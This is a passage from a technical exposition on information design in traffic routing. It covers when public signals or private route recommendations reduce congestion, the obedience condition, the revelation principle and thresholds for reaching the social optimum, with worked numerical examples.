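The planner can find the best policy in general by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The variables are the probability of each combination of state and message, and the flows after each message, multiplied by that message's probability to keep the equilibrium conditions linear. The program is easy to solve if there are few possible route sets, but their number can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

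### Why the result does not extend further

The theorem needs each of its assumptions. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* includes counterexamples with random slopes, quadratic latencies and two populations of drivers. Small examples on two parallel roads, the simplest series-parallel network with a choice of route, show how the theorem can fail.

When the state changes how fast a road congests, the average latency contains the product of the average slope and the flow. A product of two variables is neither concave nor convex, so the first step of the argument fails. Suppose road 1 takes $f_1$ in dry weather and $2f_1$ in a storm, while road 2 takes 1 in dry weather and $1+2f_2$ in a storm. The two kinds of weather are equally likely, and only the slopes depend on the weather. Informed drivers average 1 in dry weather, when they all take road 1, and 1.5 in a storm, so their overall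 average is 1.25. Uninformed drivers always send a fifth of the traffic onto road 2, and they average 1.2. They are slightly slower than informed drivers in storms, but they save more time in dry weather, when road 2 can take extra traffic without slowing down.

Random slopes do not always make full information harmful, since the arched curve in the first table also comes from a random slope. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2023) report in *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* that Massicot and Langbort (2019) worked out the optimal public signal for two roads with affine latencies, one of which does not depend on the state. Even in this small setting, the best signal can be partial. Suppose road 1 takes $1+f_1$, and road 2 takes $2f_2$ on three quarters of days and 3 on the rest (the bad days). Silence and full information both give an average travel time of 1.5.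 Announcing about half of the bad days lowers it to 1.493, a difference drivers would hardly notice.

Latencies that curve upwards with traffic cause a similar failure even if only a constant term is random. If road 1 takes $f_1$ or $f_1+1$ with equal probability and road 2 takes $f_2^2$, the expected travel time is 0.677 under silence and 0.691 under full information. This matters in practice because traffic engineers' travel-time formulas, such as the US Bureau of Public Roads formula, often rise with the fourth power of the flow.

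Public information can also increase total travel time when some drivers have no choice of road. Suppose one unit of traffic can choose between two roads, and two more units can use only road 2. Road 1 takes $f_1$ or $f_1+2$ with equal probability, and road 2 takes $f_2$, where $f_i$ is the traffic on road $i$. Without information, the drivers who have a choice all take road 1, and the expected total travel time is 6. With information, half of them move to road 2 when road 1 is slow, which saves them time but delays the two units already there. The total is then 5 when road 1 is fast and 7.5 when it is slow, an average of 6.25.

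### How hard it is to find the best public signal

On a general network, full information can be the wrong policy, and a better one can be hard to find. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) proves that it is NP-hard to find a public signal whose expected latency is guaranteed to be within a factor of $4/3-\varepsilon$ of the best one's, for any $\varepsilon>0$. The result holds even for affine latencies, a single origin and destination, and a state that affects only the constant terms. For affine latencies, revealing the state always comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best public signal, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better worst-case factor than full information does.

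The proof starts from an earlier theorem that, if tolls count as part of the social cost, some optimal set of tolls consists only of zeros and infinities. An infinite toll closes a link, so finding optimal tolls means finding the links whose closure speeds up traffic, as closing the connecting road does in Braess's paradox. Choosing tolls to within a factor of $4/3-\varepsilon$ of the best is already known to be NP-hard.

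Bhaskar and colleagues show that a planner could use public signals to solve that problem. In their construction, each state adds a delay to one link, so large that even a small probability of it keeps drivers away. A message can therefore close a link by slightly raising the probability that drivers assign to a delay there. But posteriors must average to the prior, so a planner who lowers this probability after one message must raise it after another, and cannot keep the useful links open all the time.

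To get around this, Bhaskar and colleagues place two identical copies of the network side by side, each with its own entrance link. With $m$ links in the original network, the prior gives a probability of $1/m^2$ to a delay on each link in the two copies and divides the rest equally between delays at the two entrances. The planner then needs only two messages, each with probability 1/2:

- After the first message, drivers know that there is no delay on the useful links of copy 1 or at its entrance. The delay may be on the links of copy 1 that ought to be closed, on the useful links of copy 2, or at the entrance to copy 2. All the traffic therefore uses the good part of copy 1.
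- The second message does the same with the two copies exchanged.

The two posteriors average to the prior, and traffic always behaves as if the harmful links were closed. Bhaskar and colleagues also prove the converse, that any low-cost signal in this construction yields tolls that are nearly as good. An efficient algorithm for finding good signals would therefore also find good tolls.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out fast methods for ordinary road networks. It is also consistent with the test for series-parallel networks, where the optimal policy is to reveal the state and so needs no computation. If a planner cannot work out the best signal, revealing the state is a safer default than silence. *On the role of signaling in mitigation of road-traffic congestion* (Massicot, 2019) finds that keeping drivers uninformed can be worse than the social optimum by any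 factor.

### When drivers do not know how many others are on the road

Drivers may know the roads well but not how many other people are travelling that day. Griesbach and colleagues study this case, with fixed affine latencies and random demand. Each member of a population travels with a probability that depends on the state, and the planner observes the total demand and sends a public signal.

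In their example, the travel time on one road equals the amount of traffic on it, and the other road always takes 5/6. Demand is either 1 or 1/2, with equal probability. Without a signal, everyone takes the first road, and the expected total travel time is 0.625. If the planner announces the demand, a sixth of the drivers switch to the second road when demand is high, and the expected total falls to 0.542. The social optimum is 0.451, so the announcement closes nearly half of the gap.

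A person who is travelling has some evidence that demand is high, because more people travel on busy days. In the example, a traveller thinks that a busy day has probability 2/3 rather than 1/2. In general, someone who travels expects a demand of $\bar d=E[d^2]/E[d]$, where the averages use the public posterior. With affine latencies, drivers divide among routes in the same proportions as if demand were known to be exactly $\bar d$. If $\lambda(d)$ is the equilibrium travel time at a known demand of $d$, the expected total travel time is

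$$V(\mu)=E[d]\;\lambda\!\left(\frac{E[d^2]}{E[d]}\right).$$

The shape of $V$ now depends on how travel time grows with demand. If $\lambda$ is concave in $d$, then $V$ is concave in the posterior and full information is best. On series-parallel networks, $\lambda$ is concave in $d$ by the argument for random constants. Griesbach and colleagues prove that the same test applies here, so announcing the demand is optimal for all affine latencies and all probabilities if and only if the network is series-parallel.

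In the original Braess network, too, an announcement can lengthen the average trip. Suppose demand is 1 on three quarters of days and 3 on the rest. If the demand is announced, all drivers use the connecting road on quiet days, when a trip takes 2 hours, and avoid it on busy days, when a trip takes 2.5. The average trip then takes 2.25 hours. Without the announcement, drivers always avoid the connecting road, because half of all trips fall on busy days and each driver therefore thinks a busy day is as likely as a quiet one. Trips then take 1.5 hours on quiet days and 2.5 on busy days, an average of 2 hours per trip.

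For two levels of demand, Griesbach and colleagues give an algorithm that comes as close to the best signal as the planner wants, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the required precision. For more levels, they use a linear program based on the sets of links in use. The number of these sets can grow exponentially with the size of the network, even with two levels of demand, but it stayed small in their tests on real road networks. Full information was also very often the best public signal in those tests, although the networks were not series-parallel. Announcements thus seem able to do harm on many networks but rarely do so under realistic conditions, at least with affine latencies and a single origin and destination.

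## Private route recommendations and the obedience condition

After a public signal, all drivers hold the same belief, so every route in use has the same expected travel time. A planner can avoid this restriction by privately recommending a route to each driver. In the Pigou-like network where the highway may have roadworks, private recommendations can reach the social optimum, which no public signal can do. When there are roadworks, the planner sends a sixth of drivers to the second road. The others stay on the highway because they do not know whether it has roadworks.

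### From the announced policy to the driver's choice

The planner and the drivers act in this order:

1. The planner announces a policy. For each state, it specifies a split of the traffic, meaning the share of drivers to send along each route. The policy can also list several splits for the same state, with a probability for each.
2. The planner observes the state.
3. The planner uses the split for that state, or draws one at random if there are several.
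4. The planner assigns each driver a route at random, with probabilities equal to the shares in the split. With a continuum of drivers, the traffic then matches the split exactly, even if the planner draws each driver's route independently.
5. Each driver sees only their own recommendation, updates their belief about the state and chooses a route.

Suppose for now that the policy has one split per state and that all drivers share an origin and a destination. Let $\pi_r(\theta)$ be the share of drivers sent along route $r$ in state $\theta$, and let $c_r(\theta)$ be the travel time on route $r$ in that state if everyone follows the recommendations. By Bayes' rule, a driver sent along route $r$ gives each state $\theta$ a posterior probability proportional to $p(\theta)\,\pi_r(\theta)$.

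The driver then compares route $r$ with each alternative $s$. One driver's choice does not affect the traffic, so the travel time on $s$ is $c_s(\theta)$ whether or not this driver switches to it. Following the recommendation is best if the posterior average of $c_r(\theta)-c_s(\theta)$ is zero or less for every $s$. Using the weights $p(\theta)\,\pi_r(\theta)$ in place of the posterior probabilities does not change the sign of this average, which gives the obedience inequality:

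$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\pi_r(\theta)\,\big[c_r(\theta)-c_s(\theta)\big]\le 0\quad\text{for all routes } r \text{ and } s.$$

The obedience condition weights each state by the share of drivers sent to route $r$ in that state, because a driver is more likely to get that recommendation when many others get it too. In the earlier bridge example, the two states were equally likely at first, but a message sent to twice as many drivers in one state made that state twice as likely as the other for a driver who received it.

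As Cianfanelli and colleagues point out, the inequality holds automatically for any route that the planner never recommends, because the shares for that route are all zero. The planner always has at least one obedient policy, such as recommending the no-information equilibrium every day.

The Pigou-like network satisfies the inequality. Drivers sent to the second road know that there are roadworks, so they obey because that road takes 2/3 and the highway takes 1. Drivers sent to the highway assign probability 5/11 to roadworks, since the planner sends everyone there on clear days and five sixths of drivers there on days with roadworks. They expect the highway to take 0.455 and the second road 0.485, so they obey too.

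### Checking obedience on two roads

In the running example, road 1 takes $f_1+2$, and road 2 takes $f_2+9/5+x$ in a slow state and $f_2+9/5-x$ in an equally likely fast state. The optimal flow on road 1 is $0.45+x/4$ in the slow state and $0.45-x/4$ in the fast state. Suppose the planner recommends routes in these proportions.

If everyone obeys, the travel time on road 1 minus that on road 2 is $0.1-x/2$ in the slow state and $0.1+x/2$ in the fast state. For a driver sent to road 1, the left-hand side of the obedience inequality is therefore

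$$\tfrac12\Big(0.45+\tfrac{x}{4}\Big)\Big(0.1-\tfrac{x}{2}\Big)+\tfrac12\Big(0.45-\tfrac{x}{4}\Big)\Big(0.1+\tfrac{x}{2}\Big)=0.045-\frac{x^2}{8}.$$

This is the expected loss from obeying, multiplied by the 0.45 probability of being sent to road 1. The driver obeys if it is zero or negative.

| Driver sent to road 1 | $x=0.8$ | $x=0.6$ | $x=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent to road 1, slow state | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
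| Share sent to road 1, fast state | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Posterior probability of the slow state | 13/18 (0.72) | 2/3 (0.67) | 11/18 (0.61) |
| Expected time on road 1 | 2.539 | 2.500 | 2.472 |
| Expected time on road 2 | 2.617 | 2.500 | 2.417 |
| Weighted loss from obeying | −0.035 | 0 | +0.025 |
| Best choice | Obey | Either road | Switch to road 2 |

Drivers sent to road 2 always obey, because their weighted loss, $-0.055-x^2/8$, is negative for every $x$. The optimal flows are therefore obedient exactly when $x$ is at least 0.6, as Ambrogio and colleagues found.

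In the expression $0.045-x^2/8$, the first term is the weighted loss that would result if the recommendation carried no information. Road 1 is 0.1 slower than road 2 on average over the two states, which gives $0.45\times0.1=0.045$. The second term is drivers' gain from the planner sending more of them to road 1 on the days when it is faster. This gain grows with the square of $x$ because a larger $x$ increases both the difference between the travel times and the difference between the shares.

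A recommendation meets the obedience condition if following it takes no longer, on average, than switching roads, even if it takes longer on some days. At $x=0.8$, a driver who takes road 1 saves 0.3 on a slow day but loses 0.5 on a fast day. A driver sent to road 1 expects a trip of 2.539, compared with 2.132 for a driver sent to road 2. The driver on road 1 can't get the shorter expected trip by switching, because being sent to road 1 is evidence that road 2 is slow. Before the recommendations go out, all drivers have the same chance of being sent to road 2.

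With two roads, there is also a quicker way to check obedience. A driver who ignores recommendations to take road 1 takes road 2 every day, so drivers obey those recommendations if the average travel time under the policy is no longer than the average time on road 2. Under the optimal flows, road 2 takes 2.35 on average whatever $x$ is. The average over all drivers is 2.315 at $x=0.8$, which meets the condition, and 2.375 at $x=0.4$, which does not.

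Obedience also depends on the recommendations staying private. Suppose at $x=0.8$ the planner draws each driver's route independently, and two friends compare their messages. If one was sent to road 1 and the other to road 2, both now think the slow state has probability 0.55, instead of 0.72 and 0.32 respectively. The friend sent to road 1 then expects road 2 to be faster by 0.06 and switches. If drivers could see the whole split, they would know the state.

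### Why route recommendations are enough

A planner could send many other messages, such as predicted travel times, accident warnings or a colour code. The revelation principle states that none of them can produce traffic that obedient route recommendations cannot. Ambrogio and colleagues prove it for policies with one split per state, and the proof has three steps:

1. Take any policy and the equilibrium it leads to. Let $\pi_m(\theta)$ be the share of drivers who receive message $m$ in state $\theta$, and let $y_{rm}$ be the fraction of them who then choose route $r$.
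2. Replace the messages with routes. Whenever the planner would have sent a driver message $m$, the planner now picks a route at random, choosing route $r$ with probability $y_{rm}$, and tells the driver only that route. The share of drivers sent along route $r$ is $\tilde\pi_r(\theta)=\sum_m y_{rm}\,\pi_m(\theta)$, which is exactly the share who took it under the old policy. If everyone obeys, all flows and travel times therefore stay the same.
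3. Check that drivers obey. Under the old policy, some drivers chose route $r$ after message $m$ only if no other route $s$ was faster in expectation, so $\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\pi_m(\theta)\,[c_r(\theta)-c_s(\theta)]\le0$ whenever $y_{rm}>0$. Multiplying by $y_{rm}$ and adding up over all messages gives the obedience inequality for $\tilde\pi$.

A driver who is told to take route $r$ no longer knows which message they would have received. But route $r$ was a best choice after every message that could have led to this recommendation, so it is also a best choice on average over those messages.

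The running example at $x=0.4$ shows how the replacement works. If the planner recommends the optimal flows, which are not obedient, 1/17 of the drivers sent to road 1 switch to road 2. Drivers sent to road 1 then expect the two roads to be equally fast, and the flow on road 1 is 0.518 in the slow state and 0.329 in the fast state. By the revelation principle, the planner could have recommended these flows from the start, and everyone would have obeyed. The average cost under these flows is 2.376, compared with 2.375 at the optimum and 2.4 without information, so the obedience condition reduces the possible saving only slightly here.

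Private recommendations can also reproduce the traffic that public signals produce. Instead of announcing the state, the planner can privately recommend the routes that informed drivers would take. At $x=0.6$, the planner sends 70% of drivers to road 1 in the slow state and 10% in the fast state. This gives the same traffic as an announcement, although drivers know less about the state. The best private policy is therefore never worse than the best public one.

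The principle also simplifies the planner's problem. Cianfanelli and colleagues note that a planner who can send any messages must solve one optimisation problem inside another, since judging a policy requires first computing the equilibrium it leads to. With obedient recommendations, traffic splits across the routes as recommended, and the equilibrium condition becomes a list of inequalities.

### Several splits for the same state

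Some policies need more than one split per state. In the Braess network with a connecting road that is sometimes blocked, the best public policy was to issue a warning on all blocked days and on a third of the open days. To produce the same traffic with recommendations, the planner must randomise between two splits on open days. With probability 2/3, the planner sends everyone over the connecting road, and with probability 1/3, it sends half of the drivers along each outer route.

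Write $z$ for a split, $z_r$ for the share it sends along route $r$, and $\sigma(z\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the planner uses it in state $\theta$. The travel time $c_r(z,\theta)$ now depends on the split as well as the state. The obedience inequality becomes

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_z\sigma(z\mid\theta)\,z_r\,\big[c_r(z,\theta)-c_s(z,\theta)\big]\le0\quad\text{for all routes } r \text{ and } s.$$

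*Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2023) calls a rule $\sigma$ that satisfies this condition a Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium. It is "correlated" because the recommendations can depend on the state and on one another. The revelation principle still holds, so these equilibria yield every traffic pattern that a planner can produce with any system of messages.

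A driver must now draw conclusions about both the state and the split of drivers between routes. In an example from *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, the planner sends either three quarters or half of the drivers along route 1, choosing the larger share with probability 1/2 in the first state and 1/4 in the second. If the states are equally likely, being sent along route 1 raises a driver's estimate of the probability of the first state only from 0.50 to 0.53, but that of the larger share from 0.38 to 0.47, so the recommendation is mainly evidence that route 1 will be crowded.

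On two parallel roads with affine latencies, randomising never helps a planner who wants to minimise social cost. Suppose the planner replaces the random splits in each state with their average. Total travel time in each state is a convex function of the split, so the expected social cost falls or stays the same. The expected time on each road does not change, because the time is linear in the split. The average trip therefore still takes no longer than the average time on either road, so drivers still obey, by the quicker obedience check.

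This argument fails if latencies curve upwards with traffic. Averaging the splits then also lowers the expected time on each road, which can make disobeying worthwhile. Ambrogio and colleagues add that in networks with more complicated layouts, many route splits can produce the same optimal link flows, and randomising among them may help.

### Why the state must be uncertain

Recommendations can improve traffic only because drivers do not know the state. If there is just one state and one split, the obedience inequality reduces to $\pi_r\,(c_r-c_s)\le0$, so any route the planner recommends must be at least as fast as every other route. This is Wardrop's condition for equilibrium. Recommending the even split in Pigou's example would therefore fail.

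Koessler and colleagues prove that if Beckmann's potential $\Phi$ is convex, random splits offer no way around this, even though drivers would still be uncertain about the traffic. $\Phi$ is always convex when latencies never fall with traffic.

Let $z$ be the random split under an obedient policy, and let $h$ be any fixed split. Obedient drivers do at least as well as they would by always taking route $s$. This is true for every $s$, so their average travel time is also no higher than if they ignored the recommendations and divided themselves according to $h$:

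$$E\Big[\sum_r z_r\,c_r(z)\Big]\le E\Big[\sum_r h_r\,c_r(z)\Big].$$

The rate at which the potential changes with traffic on route $r$ is $c_r$, and a convex function never lies below its tangents, so

$$\Phi(h)\ge\Phi(z)+\sum_r (h_r-z_r)\,c_r(z).$$

Taking the expected value and using the previous inequality gives $\Phi(h)\ge E[\Phi(z)]$. This holds for any split $h$, including one that minimizes the potential, so every split the planner uses must also minimize it. Every such split is a Wardrop equilibrium. If latencies strictly increase, all of these equilibria have the same link flows, so no obedient policy changes the traffic. At $x=0$ in the running example, every obedient policy gives a latency of 2.4, although the optimum is 2.395.

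The proof requires only that drivers would rather follow the recommendations than commit to one route in advance, which is a weaker assumption than the full obedience condition. The planner therefore cannot do better even if drivers have to decide whether to obey before they see their recommendation.

The result depends on congestion. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that is unpleasant when empty or full. Staying at home costs 1. Going to the bar costs 2 if nobody else is there, 0 if half the population is there and 2 if everyone is. There are three equilibria, in which nobody, a quarter or three quarters of the population goes. The average cost is 1 in each.

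A planner can lower the average cost to 2/3 even though nothing about the bar is uncertain. With probability 1/3, the planner tells everyone to stay at home, and with probability 2/3, the planner sends a random half to the bar and tells the rest to stay at home. People sent to the bar know it will be half full, so they go. People told to stay at home think the bar is equally likely to be empty or half full, so they expect a visit to cost 1 and have no reason to go. This works because extra visitors make a nearly empty bar better, whereas extra traffic never makes a road faster.

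When the state of the road network is uncertain, the planner can recommend a route that leaves a driver worse off in one state, because a gain in another state can offset the loss. This offset isn't possible when there is only one state.

### From many drivers to a continuum

The Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium is a version of the Bayes correlated equilibrium, which Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris introduced in 2016 for games with a finite number of players. In their equilibrium, a mediator who knows the state draws an action for every player and tells each player only their own. No player can gain by choosing a different action. Bergemann and Morris showed that these equilibria cover every outcome that players could reach under any information about the state.

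Koessler and colleagues replace the list of individual actions with the traffic on each route. This avoids the technical problem of describing private messages for a continuum of drivers, but it leaves open whether the simpler model describes a city with many drivers well. The two concepts differ mainly because a driver in a finite population adds some traffic to any route they switch to, making that route slightly slower than it looks. This effect disappears as each driver's share of the traffic falls towards zero.

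Koessler and colleagues prove that if a sequence of Bayes correlated equilibria converges as the drivers become more numerous and each becomes negligible, its limit is a Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium. Conversely, a large enough finite population can approximate any Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium as closely as desired, with drivers who gain almost nothing by disobeying their recommendations.

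The same analysis shows that if the planner draws each driver's route independently once the state is known, the traffic approaches a single split for that state, because chance differences largely cancel out. With 10,000 equal drivers, the standard deviation of the share on any route is at most half a percentage point. To produce several possible splits in the same state, the planner has to coordinate the recommendations, for example by randomly drawing one split for everyone.

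### Whether drivers could settle on other traffic

The obedience condition guarantees that following the recommendations is an equilibrium, but other equilibria may exist. In the bar example, people can ignore the planner and return to the equilibrium in which a quarter of them go. If everyone else does so, going to the bar has a cost of 1, the same as staying at home, and nobody gains by listening to the planner. Economists call it full implementation when every equilibrium produces the intended outcome, so the planner need not rely on people choosing the right one.

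Koessler and colleagues (2026) prove that route recommendations achieve this if the game has a strictly concave potential in every state. They measure payoffs rather than costs, so their potential is Beckmann's with the sign reversed. Parallel roads with strictly increasing latencies meet the condition. When it holds, each set of messages leads to only one equilibrium traffic pattern, as in the earlier uniqueness result for drivers with unequal information. Obeying the recommendations is an equilibrium, so it must produce that pattern.

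To avoid describing separate messages for a continuum of drivers, Koessler and colleagues divide the drivers into equal groups and give everyone in a group the same recommendation. In the running example at $x=0.8$, twenty groups are enough. The planner recommends road 1 to 13 randomly chosen groups in the slow state and to 5 in the fast state. If the intended shares cannot be written as exact fractions, or the policy uses infinitely many splits, the planner can still get as close to the intended traffic as desired.

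The same example shows that it is not an equilibrium for all drivers to ignore the recommendations. If they did, the flow on road 1 would always be 0.4. A driver sent to road 1 would expect travel times of 2.40 on road 1 and 2.76 on road 2. A driver sent to road 2 would expect 2.40 on road 1 and 2.11 on road 2. Each would therefore do better by following the recommendation.

Koessler and colleagues say they know of no similar result in the information design literature. Even when people have only two actions, full implementation usually requires complicated messages, often infinitely many. This is probably because many applications involve actions that reinforce one another. In a bank run, for example, each depositor has more reason to withdraw if others do, so either calm or panic can persist. Congestion has the opposite effect. If other drivers ignore a recommendation to leave a road, the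 road stays crowded, and each driver has more reason to leave it.

On many networks, the potential is only weakly concave in the route flows. Suppose two parallel roads, A and B, lead to a midpoint, and two more, C and D, lead from there to the destination. Sending half the drivers along A and C and half along B and D puts the same traffic on every link as pairing A with D and B with C. So the recommendations do not determine which routes drivers take, although the link flows are still unique if latencies strictly increase with traffic.

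If latency on some links does not rise with traffic, even the link flows can differ between equilibria, but expected travel times are the same in all of them. A planner who cares only about total travel time therefore still gets the intended result, but a planner with other aims may not. For example, if two roads always take an hour and one passes a school, the planner can recommend the other road to everyone, but drivers lose no time by taking the road past the school.

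## When recommendations can produce the socially optimal traffic

In the running example, drivers follow recommendations that produce the socially optimal flows if and only if $x$ is at least 0.6. Ambrogio and colleagues give a condition for when this is possible on many other networks. With two roads, it requires only that conditions vary by at least a certain amount. With three or more roads, recommendations may be unable to produce the optimum however much conditions vary.

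### Comparing routes when they are empty

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Latencies are affine and the state affects only the constant terms, so $\ell_e(f_e,\theta_e)=f_e/\alpha_e+\theta_e$. A link with a larger $\alpha_e$ congests more slowly.
- One unit of traffic travels from a single origin to a single destination.
- The link flows determine the route flows, so only one split of drivers among routes produces the optimal traffic. Parallel roads meet this condition, but two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end do not.
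- At the optimum, every route carries some traffic in every state.

Let $b_r(\theta)$ be the free-flow time of route $r$, which is how long the route takes when it is empty. It is the sum of $\theta_e$ over the route's links. Let $T_r$ be the extra time due to congestion. A link's congestion time is $f_e/\alpha_e$, but it contributes $2f_e/\alpha_e$ to marginal cost. All routes have the same marginal cost $\lambda$ at the optimum, so $2T_r+b_r=\lambda$. The travel time on route $r$ is therefore

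$$c_r=T_r+b_r=\frac{\lambda+b_r}{2},\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_r-c_s=\frac{b_r-b_s}{2}.$$

At the social optimum, the travel times of two routes differ by half as much as they do when the routes are empty. If drivers knew the state and chose their own routes, traffic would make the two travel times equal.

Write $z^*_r(\theta)$ for the optimal share of traffic on route $r$. Putting the half-difference into the obedience inequality gives

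$$E\big[z_r^*(\theta)\,\big(b_r(\theta)-b_s(\theta)\big)\big]\le0\quad\text{for all routes } r \text{ and } s.$$

Drivers can therefore ignore congestion when they decide whether to obey. They only need to compare how long they would expect each route to take if it were empty, given the recommendation they received.

Ambrogio and colleagues prove that the planner can reach the optimum if and only if this inequality holds for every pair of routes. By the revelation principle, if these recommendations cannot reach the optimum, no other system of messages can. Randomising between splits cannot help either, since each state has only one optimal split.

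The inequality is easier to interpret after separating averages from variation. If $\Delta_{rs}=E[b_r-b_s]$ is the average difference in free-flow time, the condition becomes

$$\Delta_{rs}\,E[z_r^*]\le-\operatorname{Cov}\big(z_r^*,\,b_r-b_s\big).$$

The left side is positive when route $r$ is usually slower than route $s$. The right side is large when the planner sends many more drivers along route $r$ on days when it compares well with route $s$. A recommendation to take a usually slower route must therefore be strong enough evidence that today is one of that route's better days.

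Applying the condition requires the optimal shares, which Ambrogio and colleagues write as $z_r^*=W_r+\sum_s V_{rs}(b_s-b_r)$. $W_r$ is route $r$'s share when all free-flow times are equal, and $V_{rs}$ is the increase in route $r$'s share when route $s$'s free-flow time rises by one unit. Both depend only on the network's layout and how quickly its links congest.

### The threshold for two roads

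With two roads, let $D=\theta_1-\theta_2$ be the amount by which road 1 is slower when both are empty. Equalising marginal costs makes the optimal share on road 1 proportional to $2/\alpha_2-D$, so drivers sent there obey if $E[(2/\alpha_2-D)\,D]\le0$. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the variance of $D$, and using $E[D^2]=\sigma^2+\Delta_{12}^2$, turns this into a lower limit on the variance. Doing the same for road 2 gives the full condition:

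$$\sigma^2\ge\max\Big\{\Delta_{12}\Big(\frac{2}{\alpha_2}-\Delta_{12}\Big),\;\Delta_{21}\Big(\frac{2}{\alpha_1}-\Delta_{21}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\Delta_{12}$ is the average of $D$, $\Delta_{21}=-\Delta_{12}$, and $1/\alpha_i$ is the delay on road $i$ if all the traffic uses it. At most one of the two terms is positive, because only drivers sent to the usually slower road need persuading. If the two roads are equally fast on average when empty, both terms are zero and the planner can always reach the optimum.

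In the running example, $\Delta_{12}=0.2$, $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=1$ and $\sigma^2=x^2$. The first term is $0.2\times1.8=0.36$ and the second is negative, which gives the threshold $x=0.6$.

The condition can be hard to meet on congested roads. Suppose sending all the traffic down either road would add 30 minutes to the trip, and road 1 is on average 5 minutes slower when empty. The variance must then be at least $5\times55=275$, a standard deviation of almost 17 minutes. If road 1 is only 1 minute slower, a standard deviation of about 8 minutes is enough. The required standard deviation is therefore lower when the gap is smaller, but it is a larger multiple of the gap.

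Tavafoghi and Teneketzis found this threshold earlier, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, for a safe road with a known condition and a risky road with a random one. They presented a first version in 2017. Their roads congest equally quickly ($\alpha_1=\alpha_2=1$), so the threshold is $\sigma^2\ge2|\Delta|-\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the roads. They remark that other latency functions lead to a similar condition that also involves higher moments of the state, such as skewness.

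The threshold arises because putting the optimal number of drivers on the road that is worse on average makes it slower than the other by half the average gap, and the planner needs information valuable enough to outweigh that half-gap. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis instead say that uninformed drivers strictly prefer the road that is better on average. This is not quite right, since drivers use both roads without information and the roads must therefore be equally fast in expectation, but the conclusion is the same. The information must also be new to drivers. In simulations of two consecutive days, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis find that the planner achieves less if drivers on the risky road saw its condition the day before and conditions tend to persist.

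### The running example below the threshold

If $x$ is below 0.6, the planner has to settle for the best obedient policy. Finding that policy requires numerical methods on most networks, but here we can solve for it exactly.

Describe a policy by the average flow $m$ on road 1 and by the amount $d$ that the planner adds to this flow in the slow state and subtracts in the fast state. The social cost is then

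$$C=2.395-\frac{x^2}{8}+2\,(m-0.45)^2+2\Big(d-\frac{x}{4}\Big)^2.$$

If each policy is a point $(m,d)$, its cost exceeds the optimal cost by twice its squared distance from the optimal point $(0.45,\,x/4)$. The no-information policy is the point $(0.4,\,0)$ and the full-information policy is $(0.4,\,x/2)$. Both are the same distance from the optimal point, which is another way to see why they cost the same.

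Drivers sent to road 1 obey if $2m^2+2d^2-0.8m-xd\le0$. This inequality describes a disc with centre $(0.2,\,x/4)$ and radius $\sqrt{0.64+x^2}/4$. The optimal point is 0.25 to the right of the centre, so it is in the disc exactly when $x\ge0.6$. For smaller $x$, the best policy is the point in the disc closest to the optimum:

$$d=\frac{x}{4},\qquad m=0.2+\frac{\sqrt{0.64+x^2}}{4}.$$

Drivers sent to road 2 also obey under this policy, and its cost is

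$$C=2.6-\frac{\sqrt{0.64+x^2}}{4}.$$

| $x$ | No information or full information | Best private recommendations | Social optimum | Share of possible saving achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 2.395 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2.400 | 2.394 | 2.390 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 2.400 | 2.376 | 2.375 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 2.400 | 2.350 | 2.350 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 2.400 | 2.315 | 2.315 | 100% |

The best policy always uses the optimal value of $d$. The planner can move the right number of drivers between the roads as the state changes, but cannot get enough of them onto road 1 on average. At $x=0.4$, the average flow on road 1 is 0.424 instead of 0.45. This shortfall does very little harm, so missing the threshold matters much less than one would expect from the all-or-nothing condition.

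The average trip gets shorter as the uncertainty $x$ rises, both below and above the threshold. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis help explain this by splitting the possible saving into two parts. In the running example, the saving is $\Delta_{12}^2/8+\sigma^2/8=0.005+x^2/8$. The first part comes from correcting the selfish choices drivers make based on the roads' average conditions, and the second from adapting traffic to the state. A larger $x$ gives the planner more to adapt to and makes drivers more willing to follow recommendations. The benefit would be smaller if drivers disliked unpredictable trips, rather than caring only about their average travel time.

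### When a road is sometimes empty or congests at a random rate

The planner can sometimes reach the optimum even when the optimum leaves a road empty in some states, as in the Pigou-like network, where all drivers took the highway on clear days. More generally, Cianfanelli and colleagues prove that the planner can reach the optimum on two roads whose free-flow times are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however quickly each road congests. This includes cases where one road should be empty in some states.

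Recommendations can produce the socially optimal traffic on any two roads with fixed slopes if the roads have equal average free-flow times. At the optimum, the share of drivers that the planner sends to road 1, multiplied by the extra time they spend there compared with road 2, is never more than $\tfrac12W_1D$, whether or not both roads are in use. The average of $D$ is zero, so the average of this product is at most zero, which is the obedience condition for road 1. The same argument works for road 2.

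Random slopes can break this result. Cianfanelli and colleagues show that equal averages still suffice if the slopes are independent of the free-flow times and both roads are always in use at the optimum, but not in general if the slopes and free-flow times are related. Suppose road 1 always takes $f_1+2$. Road 2 takes $3f_2+1.6$ on half of all days and $f_2+2.4$ on the others, so both roads have an average free-flow time of 2. The optimal flow on road 1 is 0.7 on the first kind of day, when road 1 takes 0.2 longer than road 2, and 0.6 on the second kind, when it takes 0.2 less. The planner sends more drivers to road 1 on the days when it is slower, because road 2 congests quickly on those days. Drivers told to take road 1 can therefore infer that it is more likely to be the slower road, and they do better on average by switching.

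### Three roads affected by the same weather

With three or more parallel roads, equal averages no longer guarantee that the planner can reach the optimum, even if the slopes are fixed. Ambrogio and colleagues show that the planner can reach it if the roads' free-flow times are also uncorrelated. This is a strong requirement, because a storm usually slows several roads at once.

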